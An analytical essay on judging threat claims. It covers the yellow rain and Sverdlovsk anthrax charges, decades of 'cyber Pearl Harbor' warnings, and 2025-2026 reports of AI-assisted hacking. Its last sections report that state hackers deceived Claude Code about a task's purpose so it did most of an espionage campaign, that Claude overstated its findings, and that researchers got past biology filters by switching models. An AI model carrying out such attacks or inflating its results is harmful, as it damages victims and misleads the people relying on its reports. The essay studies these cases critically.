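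Between 1983 and 1986, a joint team from the State and Defense Departments checked the reports more carefully, by interviewing earlier witnesses again and looking for other people who had been in the same place. One man who had said he saw a gas attack and six deaths now said he had only heard about them. A resistance leader who had lived on the slopes of Phu Bia for eight years had never seen an attack. Three families from neighboring houses gave dates for the same attack that were more than four months apart, although the early reports often gave the exact day. In November 1985 the team told Washington that information about yellow rain in Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The government did not publish this finding, and Meselson and Robinson learned of it from declassified telegrams.

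The two official American reports listed some 400 attacks, but nobody ever recovered a shell or rocket containing the poison. Many of the attacks would have required tons of it, because inhaled T-2 is only about as deadly as phosgene, a gas armies used in the First World War.

### The case that defenders still make

*Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (Katz and Singer, 2007) is the most thorough defense of the charge. Katz was a consultant to the State Department. He and Singer went through 8,529 declassified pages, sorted the evidence into twelve blocks and rated each for reliability and for how well it fitted three explanations. Deliberate attack averaged 7.64 out of 10, natural causes 5.42 and fabrication 3. They concluded that somebody had used a lethal chemical or toxin, but could not say which one, who was responsible or why it was used.

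They correctly object that the bee theory does not explain 69 reported attacks in Afghanistan, where nobody has observed such bee flights, or the quarter of all reports that did not involve aircraft. It also does not explain why people fell ill. But Meselson and Robinson do not use bees to explain all of this. They think that disease, smoke, explosions and riot-control agents such as tear gas could account for the symptoms, which is likely enough among people fleeing a war. At his 1991 Senate confirmation hearing to become CIA director, Robert Gates said that the agency's allegation of Soviet chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been "false."

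A bigger problem is that the scoring counts the same refugee testimony more than once. Several of the twelve blocks, including the attack records, the interviews and the press reports, depend at least partly on it. Katz and Singer also give weight to the fact that more than 60 percent of the reports from 1979 to 1982 matched known battles or flights. But Hmong villages were under frequent attack, so many mistaken reports would have matched too.

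The two sides disagree about the blood and urine tests. Katz and Singer write that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive and that every comparison sample was negative. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 military intelligence report in which 24 of 146 people in the comparison group were positive. Since both groups have 146 people, the figures suggest that somebody may have mislabeled one, but the samples no longer exist, so nobody can retest them.

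Tucker is more cautious than either side. He thinks the official investigation was badly flawed, but he leaves open the possibility that Vietnamese or Laotian forces used some unidentified harassing agent, which the evidence can't exclude. That is a much weaker claim than the one Haig made in Berlin.

### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In January 1980, a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt published the first press account of the Sverdlovsk outbreak that gave the correct place and time. Its anonymous source described an explosion at a military site and about a thousand deaths. When the American embassy asked for an explanation that March, the Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. American officials rejected this explanation but kept most of their evidence secret.

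Independent scientists heard the Soviet account in detail in April 1988, when doctors who had handled the outbreak toured the United States. The doctors reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. Of the cases, 79 were intestinal and 17 were skin infections. They said that a 29-ton lot of badly sterilized bone meal had infected livestock, and that the owners had then sold the meat illegally. While a patient is alive, anthrax that starts in the lungs looks much like anthrax that starts in the gut, so the diagnosis depended on autopsies, and the doctors showed color photographs of diseased intestines.

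Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called this account "plausible and consistent with what is known" about anthrax. The Federation of American Scientists, which published his article in its newsletter, wrote that the evidence for both American charges was "largely discredited." Meselson had good reason to take the doctors seriously, since anthrax was common among livestock in the region and the largest earlier outbreak of fatal human anthrax in the Soviet medical literature had probably come from sausage. But he wrote that further Soviet openness might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt" that the outbreak was natural. That was a mild case of threat deflation, because nearly all his information came from officials of the accused government. Still, he did not treat the matter as closed, and he reported that participants in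 the talks had agreed to jointly study the tissue samples, the survivors and the pattern of cases further.

The Soviet account was discredited after the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who was the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB, the Soviet secret police, had "admitted that our military developments were the cause." He gave no details, and the head of his own committee on biological disarmament soon expressed doubt. But Russian pathologists had kept their notes and specimens, and Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that these showed the victims had inhaled the spores.

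### Mapping the victims

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson's team reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with relatives and survivors, and a list the Russian government had used to compensate families. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. The team knew where 66 of the patients, including some survivors, lived and worked. They mapped where each of these patients had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April, and 60 of the 66 locations fell in a narrow strip about 4 kilometers long, with Compound 19, a military microbiology laboratory, at its northern end.

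Five men who lived and worked elsewhere helped to fix the date. They had attended army reserve classes that began on Monday, April 2, at a base next to the laboratory. The first known patient fell ill on April 4. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of April 2 and almost never came from that direction during the rest of the month. Beyond the city, livestock died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. The Soviet doctors had dated the first animal case to March 29, but the earliest that Meselson's team could confirm was April 5, after people had begun to fall ill.

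The team used the wind and the share of people infected to estimate that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. Meselson called the study "definitive proof," according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* (1994). The study proved where the spores came from, but not what the laboratory had been doing with them. Officers there had told Russian reporters that the laboratory was working on a vaccine.

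### The program that the West had missed

Defectors provided much of the information missing from the map. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Kenneth Alibek defected to the West in 1992. Alibek had been deputy head of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that the Soviet Union set up in 1974, two years after it signed the treaty. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people, and its work included developing antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Western governments had suspected some military sites, including the one in Sverdlovsk, but had largely missed Biopreparat, so they underestimated the overall Soviet threat even though they overstated one part of it.

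Alibek doubted the yellow rain charge. He told Tucker that the Soviet Union had stopped working on toxins for warfare after 1973, and that he could not imagine it making large amounts of mold poison without his knowledge. The program kept its branches separate, so he might not have known about all of them. Even so, the defectors' accounts show that a government can run a huge illegal weapons program and still be innocent of a particular charge.

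Defectors can exaggerate too. Alibek told the American television program Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter, and that deaths could have reached the hundreds of thousands if the wind had blown toward the city. But in the factory building with the most cases, only about 2 percent of workers fell ill. Even if that rate had applied to all 1.2 million residents of Sverdlovsk, there would have been 24,000 cases.

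### What an outsider could have used in 1982

By the end of 1982, a careful outsider had more evidence to examine about yellow rain than about Sverdlovsk. Several countries held samples, and American officials had just admitted that theirs contained pollen. The obvious step was to ask the government to divide each sample among independent laboratories, mix in harmless samples and publish all the results. The charge was far from "thoroughly convincing," but it was too early to call it false, because outsiders did not yet know how many tests had failed to find the poison and two university chemists had reported finding it.

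There were no samples from Sverdlovsk to share, but the two explanations made different predictions. Tainted meat would have caused disease in the gut, with cases wherever people had bought it, while a leak would have caused disease that began in the lungs, with cases downwind. Anyone allowed into the city could have tested these predictions, but in 1982 the fair conclusion was that the question remained open. Meselson's team tested them there ten years later. Checking the bee explanation took less than a year after Seeley suggested it, because the bees also lived in Thailand, where scientists could travel freely.

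The Soviet Union kept independent scientists out of Sverdlovsk, and Laos and Vietnam kept United Nations investigators away from the alleged attack sites. But the lack of physical evidence counted more against the yellow rain accusation. Hundreds of attacks over several years should have left at least one contaminated shell for refugees to carry across the border, as they had carried the yellow powder. A single leak of less than a gram in a Soviet city would have left nothing an outsider could find.

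The accuser's motives did not help to show which charge was true, because the motives were the same for both. Both accusations began under President Jimmy Carter and continued under President Ronald Reagan, whose administration was modernizing American chemical weapons and wanted to show that the Soviet Union cheated on treaties. Tucker writes that the officials in charge of the yellow rain investigation had "a strong political stake in the outcome," and they had just as much at stake over Sverdlovsk. Someone who dismissed both charges because of these motives would have been wrong about the anthrax.

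Soviet denials were an even worse guide, because the government denied both charges and its false story about Sverdlovsk was much more convincing than what it said about yellow rain. Its scientists told the United Nations that American herbicides had caused elephant grass to spread across Vietnam, and that poisonous mold from the grass had drifted into Laos and Cambodia. Western scientists found this far-fetched, and the explanation made the Soviet Union look guilty of something it had probably not done.

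## Warnings of a cyber catastrophe since the 1990s

For more than thirty years, American officials have warned that hackers could black out the country, crash its trains and paralyze its banks in one surprise attack. They usually call this an "electronic," "digital" or "cyber" Pearl Harbor. No such attack has happened, but hackers have cut off electricity, stopped the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast and caused billions of dollars of damage with a single piece of software. The warnings were therefore better founded than the charge about yellow rain, but much less accurate than the charge about Sverdlovsk.

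### How the phrase spread

The computer security writer Winn Schwartau used the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" before Congress in 1991, though *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Straub, 2021) lists three other people who might also be credited with the phrase. In 1995 Ronald Gove of SAIC, a government contractor, said that anyone could do a lot of damage with "a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience," according to Elon University's collection of old predictions. The CIA's director used the Pearl Harbor phrase in June 1996, according to a search of news archives described in *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'* (Perera, 2012). A month later the deputy attorney general told senators that such an attack would happen "at some point."

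These warnings had little evidence behind them. That same June, *Security in Cyberspace* (1996), a staff statement from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, conceded that the government had "little data" for a reliable assessment, then called what the government did know "extremely disturbing." *Government Executive* (1997), a magazine for federal managers, suggested that shutting off Detroit's power "might be a simple matter of guessing" a password.

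The most popular number was 250,000, supposedly the count of hacker intrusions into Pentagon computers in 1995. George Smith's 1998 article in Issues in Science and Technology, *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, traced it to a defense agency that had received about 500 reports. The agency believed that only 0.2 percent of intrusions were ever reported, so it multiplied 500 by 500. Newspapers and officials repeated the result hundreds of times, usually without mentioning the 500 reports, much as the figure of 500 Soviet missiles had circulated without its caveats. The confirmed incidents were small. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace* describes a young Swede who jammed emergency telephone lines in Miami in 1997 and paid a fine worth $345.

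The warnings soon supported government decisions. In January 1997 a Pentagon advisory board recommended spending $580 million on research into computer security. One of the report's main authors was an executive at SAIC, which sold computer security services. In May 1998, after a presidential commission studied the danger, President Bill Clinton ordered agencies to protect the country's critical infrastructure. The phrase became much more common after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2009 the Pentagon set up Cyber Command to fight in computer networks.

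Defense Secretary Leon Panetta gave the best-known version of this warning in a speech in New York on October 11, 2012. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, Panetta (2012) first described attacks that had already happened. Attackers had recently slowed the websites of large banks, and a virus called Shamoon had wiped more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. He said that intruders had also got into some of the systems that control American chemical, electricity and water plants. He then described what attackers "could" do, such as derail trains full of lethal chemicals, contaminate city water or shut down the power grid across much of the country. He warned that several of these attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor."

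Panetta gave no probability for any of this. Shamoon had ruined office computers, but the oil kept flowing. Panetta's whole warning depended on the step from wiped computers to derailed trains, and he offered no evidence for it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'*, James Lewis, a security expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, found the surprise attack in the analogy easy to imagine, but could hardly think of a cyberattack that would kill a lot of people.

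Panetta wanted Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012. He also defended the military's spending of more than $3 billion a year on cybersecurity and announced broader rules for when the military could act. The Senate blocked the bill again the following month, and in February 2013 President Barack Obama issued a weaker executive order.

### The case that this was threat inflation

A year before the speech, Brito and Watkins (2011) had argued in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* that such warnings resembled the campaign for the Iraq War. They worried that fear would lead to needless rules for the internet. Both worked at the Mercatus Center, a George Mason University research center that generally prefers markets to regulation.

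Brito and Watkins began with the evidence the public could check. In 2008 a CSIS commission had written about cybersecurity, "It is a battle we are losing." Part of its evidence was that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compared a probe to trying a doorknob, which any amateur can do. The commission also listed real cases of espionage, but someone who can steal files can't necessarily shut down a power grid.

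In their 2010 bestseller *Cyber War*, Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake described an attack that would set refineries on fire, derail trains, black out the country and kill several thousand people. They wrote that a hostile state could do all this "in fifteen minutes" and told readers, "These are not hypotheticals." But most of the evidence that readers could check concerned denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with requests until it stops responding. Clarke and Knake themselves considered these attacks primitive. They partly blamed a computer worm for the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, although the official inquiry had found no malicious software and blamed, among other things, overgrown trees that touched power lines. They also blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil that three investigations had traced to soot and dust on insulators.

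Much of the remaining evidence was secret. The CSIS commission had received classified briefings, and Clarke and Knake asked how anyone could convince the public "when there is no evidence you can give them." They thought Russia was probably saving its best cyber weapons for a war with the United States. They may have been right, but they were treating the absence of serious attacks as a sign of danger, just as the Air Force had treated the absence of Soviet missiles as a sign of secrecy.

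Brito and Watkins then traced how a few anonymous claims came to look like many independent ones. In April 2009 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed intelligence officials, that foreign spies had left hostile software in the American power grid. A congresswoman quoted the article at a hearing. When Clarke and Knake made the same claim in their book, a reviewer for *The New York Times* cited the article as support. The article had also quoted a CIA official who said hackers had caused blackouts abroad, and Clarke and Knake relied on the same official for their mistaken story about Brazil. This is the closest parallel with Iraq, where Vice President Cheney cited a newspaper report on the aluminum tubes that was itself based on what officials in his own administration had told the paper.

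Contractors and local communities stood to gain from federal spending on information security, which analysts expected to reach $10.5 billion a year by 2015. Mike McConnell, a former intelligence chief who kept warning that the country would lose a cyberwar, was a vice president of one such contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. Communities in 18 states competed to host Cyber Command, and Bossier City, Louisiana, built an $11 million "cyber fortress" with a moat.

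Brito and Watkins showed that Clarke and Knake claimed far more than their public evidence supported. They were less successful in challenging the broader claim that American networks were badly protected. A warning that outsiders can't check isn't necessarily inflated, and they seem to have partly accepted this. In their April 2011 draft, they wrote that the alarmists lacked clear public evidence of "a serious threat," but in the journal version they called the risks from criminals and hostile states "no doubt real and pressing."

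### The reply from Princeton

A point-by-point reply to the draft, *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, appeared on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. It accepts that probing a computer, like rattling a doorknob, is not burglary, but adds that people whose doorknobs rattle thousands of times a day live in a bad neighborhood. Frequent probing is a good reason to secure a computer, but it is hardly any evidence of a coming catastrophe, because automated programs probe every computer on the internet and would do so even if no government were planning an attack.

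The post also compares demanding public proof to demanding an exact count of foreign spies before funding the CIA, and argues for relying on experts instead. Waiting for full public proof would be foolish, but the aluminum tubes showed how relying on experts the public cannot hear can go wrong. Outside specialists with security clearances could examine the secret evidence and publish their disagreements, which would address most of both sides' worries.

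CITP is right that attackers had already hit physical systems, including waterworks, though it gives no example. In one case in 2000, a disgruntled man who had worked for a contractor on the sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, sent radio commands to its pumps and spilled about 800,000 liters of raw sewage. Most attackers would not have his inside knowledge of the system.

CITP's post concedes that hackers did not cause the 2003 blackout, but argues that whatever can happen by accident can also happen on purpose. This shows that a deliberate blackout is possible, but says little about how likely one is. Several things had to go wrong on the same afternoon in 2003, and an attacker would need to know the grid well enough to make them go wrong together. The post also agrees, "reluctantly," that contractors were chasing money, but notes that researchers had worried about the problem long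 before the money arrived. This is a fair defense, because SAIC's sales could not show whether the grid was safe, just as Washington's motives could not show whether the Sverdlovsk charge was true.

### Would society fall apart?

In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson (2011) assumed for the sake of argument that hackers could disable infrastructure on a huge scale, and asked whether panic and collapse would follow. To answer this, he looked at how people had responded when they lost infrastructure in other ways.

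In the 1920s and 1930s, military theorists in Britain and the United States thought that modern societies were so interdependent that bombing would quickly paralyze them. New York had several blackouts in the 1930s without serious disorder, but the theorists replied that a deliberate attack would be different. Bombing in the Second World War destroyed more cities than any earlier conflict, yet Britain, Germany and Italy increased their electricity generation. In Hiroshima, survivors restored power to some areas within a day of the atomic bomb.

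Later disasters followed the same pattern. On September 11, 2001, nearly half a million people left Lower Manhattan in an unplanned evacuation. The 2003 blackout affected 50 million people and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion, but New Yorkers calmly directed traffic themselves. Johansmeyer (2025), who comes from the insurance industry, compared past blackouts and likewise thinks the fear of riots after a cyberattack "may be misplaced."

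This is good evidence against social collapse, but people can die in a disaster even when everyone behaves well. Lawson writes that the 2003 blackout killed few people if any, and mentions one count of eleven. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. That blackout lasted only about two days, and nobody knows how a rich country would cope with one that lasted two months. Still, anyone who predicts that a cyberattack would cause social collapse has to explain why it would frighten people more than bombing did.

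### What the attacks did

The United States helped carry out the first cyberattack known to have wrecked industrial machinery. American and Israeli intelligence agencies built Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in June 2010, to sabotage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Straub describes how it sent the machines harmful commands while showing their operators false readings. Albright's research institute estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months. Brito and Watkins cited Stuxnet as the kind of evidence they wanted, because anyone could analyze the code, but they added that one such weapon didn't show how likely anyone was to attack a power grid.

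On December 23, 2015, hackers from Russian military intelligence cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had spent months inside the networks of three electricity companies before opening the circuit breakers by remote control. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power within about six hours. A second attack, in December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. *Government Executive* was right in 1997 that an intruder could switch off a city's power remotely, but doing so took much more than guessing a password, and the outages were short.

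NotPetya did the most damage. In June 2017 the same Russian agency hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the software spread around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers. Skeptics had not predicted this either. Smith argued in Issues in Science and Technology that viruses make poor weapons because they spread unpredictably and may hit their makers. NotPetya did hit Russian companies, but Smith also thought that if somebody released a few extra viruses in a war, probably no one would notice.

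The attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 was cruder. A criminal gang got in with a stolen password for an old account that required no second proof of identity, then locked the company's business computers. The company shut down the pipeline itself as a precaution, though it carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. It paid a ransom of $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline after five days. Thousands of gas stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks, so people do not always stay as calm as they did in Lawson's examples.

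When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many experts expected crippling cyberattacks. Russian hackers knocked out tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe about an hour before the invasion, and they wiped computers in many Ukrainian offices. But the government kept working, and in April Ukrainian defenders stopped an attack on electrical substations. Russian missiles and drones later did far more damage to the grid than hackers ever had. Ukraine had eight years of practice and extensive help from Western companies, so a less prepared country might have fared worse. The attacks also continued, and in December 2023 hackers cut off service to most of the 24 million customers of Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, some of them for days.

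### Large losses without a collapse

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts the cost of catastrophic cyberattacks by governments at $40 billion over 26 years, or about $1.5 billion a year, whereas people had feared hundreds of billions or even trillions. The average may be a poor guide now that attackers can use AI. Ordinary internet crime costs more, with victims reporting $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI for 2024 alone, mostly from fraud. Other losses are hard to price. For example, hackers probably working for China stole 21.5 million background-check files from the U.S. government's personnel office.

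These losses are large, but they built up over thousands of separate incidents, whereas the warnings described a single attack that would paralyze the country. People who gave the warnings sometimes blurred this difference. Amit Yoran, a former head of the government's cybersecurity division, said in 2009 that a "cyber-9/11" had already happened, but "slowly so we don't see it." If years of theft count as a September 11, no record could prove the prediction wrong. It is fairer to credit the people who gave these warnings with foreseeing that hackers would reach power companies and pipelines, and to hold them to what they said about speed, scale and deaths.

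Expecting a cyber catastrophe may have distracted the United States from other kinds of attack. In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Lawson and Middleton trace the Pearl Harbor analogy from 1991 to 2016 and find that officials kept it going while the news media repeated it uncritically. They write that many people now argue the United States was watching for the wrong kind of attack when Russia interfered in the 2016 election. This is plausible but hard to prove, since a government can watch for more than one threat at a time.

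### Right about the rhetoric, less so about the remedies

The critics were right about the rhetoric. Even CSIS, whose commission had said the country was losing, later agreed with much of their view. CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* calls warning of imminent catastrophe "possibly a reasonable strategy 22 years ago, but no longer."

Brito and Watkins were not exactly wrong about spending, because they never opposed all of it and wrote that companies and agencies "clearly must invest" in security. The losses since then would have justified spending a great deal on backups, software updates and second login checks, but those losses give much less support to McConnell's proposal to redesign the internet so that officials could more easily trace who had done what.

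Their skepticism about regulation has held up less well. In his 2012 speech, Panetta complained that "too few companies have invested in even basic cybersecurity" and asked for minimum standards for power plants, water plants and pipelines. The bill failed, and pipeline companies had only voluntary guidelines until the Colonial shutdown nine years later, after which the government imposed its first mandatory rules on them. Nobody can say whether a law passed in 2012 would have closed that old account, but Panetta had much better evidence that basic precautions were needed than that a cyber Pearl Harbor was coming.

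The catastrophe may also have never come because people listened to the warnings. Perera raised this possibility in 2012 and thought the United States had become more secure, but he doubted that this explained much. The same question arises about the Y2K computer bug. Better defenses can't be the main reason no catastrophe came before 2012, because the people giving the warnings were still complaining then that the defenses were bad. Perera's other explanation fits better. A country that crippled the United States would face a furious response, so it would try only as part of a larger conflict that it thought worth the risk. Preparation clearly helped Ukraine in 2022, but Ukraine had learned from real attacks as well as from warnings.

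If fear of retaliation is the main reason no cyber catastrophe has happened, it may not prevent one in a war between the United States and China. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese government hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that does research for the government, wants the country to prepare for attacks that last weeks or months. Clarke and Knake had written in 2010 that foreign hackers had planted "logic bombs" all over the electric grid, but they gave readers no way to check. The agencies made the narrower claim that hackers had access, and they published the hackers' methods so that companies could search their own networks for signs of them.

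## Reports that attackers already use AI

The warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor were predictions, so the people who made them could always say the attack was still to come. Claims that criminals and spies already use AI should be easier to check, because there should be records of what they did. Three such claims drew wide attention in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 researchers blamed AI for 80 percent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money, with almost no evidence. That November Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported that Chinese spies had used Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign. In September 2026 Anthropic described five biology projects in cautious terms, and some news outlets reported them as work on biological weapons.

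### Where the 80 percent came from

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 2,800 ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity software. The summary states that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks," but the paper later makes a much weaker claim, that 80.83 percent of the attacks "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI."

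The weaker claim is about whether a gang uses AI at all. If a gang asked a chatbot to fix the grammar in one ransom note, every attack it carried out that year would count under this method. Siegel and colleagues describe no attempt to find out whether AI played a part in any particular attack.

They labeled eight gangs "AI-enabled." LockBit, the largest, had 815 attacks, RansomHub had 548 and Akira had 314. All eight together had 2,272, which is 80.83 percent of the 2,811 attacks they gave as the total number of recorded ransomware attacks.

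But 2,811 was the total for only ten gangs, not for all ransomware. Their 2024 attacks, listed in another table in the paper, add up to exactly that number. Play and Medusa, the two gangs not among the eight, account for the missing 539. The percentage is therefore the eight gangs' share of the attacks by all ten. The table's heading describes all ten as associated with AI, so the same method could have produced 100 percent by counting all of them.

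The claim depends entirely on the labels, and the sources for them are poor. For LockBit the paper cites *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors*, a 2023 advisory from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, and its partners. It lists dozens of tools that LockBit's hackers used, nearly all of them ordinary free software. CISA advises employers to train their staff because systems such as ChatGPT make malicious emails harder to recognize, but it does not write that LockBit used such a system. For RansomHub the paper cites CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024), which does not mention AI in explaining how that gang breaks in and encrypts files.

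The paper's source for Akira is a web page with the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title, which is a forecast and not evidence of what happened in 2024. FunkSec is the only one of the eight whose cited source has a title describing AI use already under way. FunkSec had 74 attacks, or 2.6 percent of the 2,811, and AI may not have mattered in all of them.

LockBit had also grown large before chatbots could have helped it much. CISA ranked it the most widely deployed ransomware in the world in 2022, and ChatGPT came out on November 30 of that year.

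The paper seems to treat almost any automation or cunning as AI. It calls NotPetya an "AI-powered" attack, but that software spread by copying itself from one computer to the next. It also attributes the timing of LockBit's attacks, at night, on weekends and on holidays, to "AI models", although burglars have long chosen such times without AI.

### Six months in circulation

The claim became stronger as it spread. According to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, which carries text from the technology site The Register, MIT Sloan published a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence." Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told security professionals that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical." TechRadar's headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, went further by implying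 that someone had examined the other 20 percent and found no AI.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many of these gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and wrote that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the WannaCry attack in 2017, said he had laughed at the title and even harder at the methodology. He also complained that some of the gangs the paper presented as AI users had disbanded before 2023.

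Beaumont alleged that Siegel and other MIT academics sat on Safe Security's advisory board, and that the paper did not disclose it. The cover page does show that two of the authors worked for the company. One of the paper's recommendations, on using AI to measure cyber risk, cites a Safe Security article about the company's own product. The paper should have disclosed any such ties, but its calculation would be just as bad without them.

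MIT Sloan took the paper down in late 2025 and put up a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews." Siegel said its main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it," which suggests that the paper's figure, though given to two decimal places, was not a measurement.

The correction did not reach everyone who had read the claim. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* points out that the same TechRadar writer covered both the original figure and its withdrawal. The second article did not mention the first, and TechRadar had not corrected the first.

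Beaumont went too far in the other direction when he wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing." He cited the firms that investigate attacks for victims, which keep finding the same old causes, mainly stolen passwords and devices that nobody had updated. That is good evidence about how hackers get in but much weaker evidence about whether they use AI, because an investigator who finds that someone logged in with a stolen password usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the commands that followed. The company that runs the model often can, because it has the conversations.

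### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) was based on conversations of this kind. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed a group using Claude Code, its coding tool, to break into organizations' networks, and concluded that the group worked for the Chinese state. Over ten days it traced about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

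The hackers had built software that gave Claude one task after another, and they misled it about the work's purpose. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. At the busiest times Claude received several requests a second, which is strong evidence that nobody was typing them.

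The company did not explain how it arrived at 80 to 90 percent. Even if the estimate is right, it measures the share of the work AI did, not how much difference AI made. An ordinary scanning program also does nearly all the work of a scan. Estimating the uplift would require knowing how many of the 30 targets the same group could have broken into without AI. A well-funded state group could probably have broken into a handful of them, though perhaps more slowly and at greater cost.

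Anthropic included details that someone who only wanted to frighten readers would have left out. Claude "frequently overstated findings," sometimes claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which the company called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic had less support for its broader conclusions. It wrote that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now "potentially" carry out attacks on this scale, but its only example was a state-sponsored group that it described as well resourced. It also thought other companies' models were probably open to the same misuse, but acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude.

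Security researchers objected that the company had published no technical indicators, which are traces such as internet addresses and file names that other organizations can search for on their own networks. The 13-page report contains none and names no victims. By comparison, CISA's advisory on RansomHub has pages of addresses and file names, with a warning that some are years old and need checking before anyone blocks them.

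There may have been good reasons for leaving them out. The hackers relied mostly on freely available tools, so their files would not have stood out much, and Anthropic says it notified affected organizations and the authorities directly. But Anthropic did not give these as reasons. Outsiders had to rely on one company's account of what its customers had done, much as readers of Clarke and Knake's *Cyber War* had to take the "logic bombs" in the power grid on trust. Anthropic's account was more believable because it was specific and the company had seen the activity itself.

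Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the report, which ended by recommending that defenders use AI. But a company gains little from announcing that spies used its product to steal from potential customers.

### What came to light in 2026

The next report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), largely dealt with the objection. It covers December 2025 to August 2026, gives technical indicators for several of its cases, and contains better evidence that AI use had spread beyond one Chinese group.

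In one case, hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They used Claude at every stage and stole email records from at least eight of the organizations. Microsoft had described one of their methods in July 2026, which independently supports the claim that the hacking took place, but the evidence for what Claude did comes only from Anthropic.

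Other cases involved criminals. People connected to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, and Anthropic writes that AI agents did nearly all the work. Another victim, a technology provider, lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records.

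These harms had real victims, so the evidence now covers actual damage as well as capability. It also supports some claims that Anthropic had made too early. Anthropic's 2026 cases include several criminals working for money and a politically motivated hacker using stolen access to Claude, each with many victims. The company judges that a campaign like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That estimate comes from its own analysts, but it is supported by documented cases, which the similar claim in November 2025 was not.

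The same evidence does not support the 80 percent figure. Siegel and colleagues were writing about 2023 and 2024, and what criminals did in 2026 cannot show what LockBit did then. The figure is also a share of all attacks, which individual cases cannot establish, however many there are.

Beaumont's point about stolen passwords is compatible with heavy use of AI. One ShinyHunters operator got into most of their known victims' systems with leaked passwords and access keys. An investigator called in afterward would have recorded stolen credentials, the usual cause.

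### Five biology projects

The September 2026 report also has a biology section, which received much of the attention. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development." Three involve viruses and two involve venoms and toxins. All five are dual-use research, meaning the same results could help someone make a medicine or a weapon. The stated aim of one of the toxin projects was to find new painkillers and antidepressants.

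Anthropic was careful about what it claimed. It called the people involved working scientists and added, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It thought the cases showed that state-connected researchers kept getting around its restrictions, not that a biological threat made worse by Claude was imminent. In the case that came closest to a dangerous virus, a researcher spent weeks using two of Anthropic's weakest models because filters on the better ones blocked such work. The company judged that Claude had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and planning.

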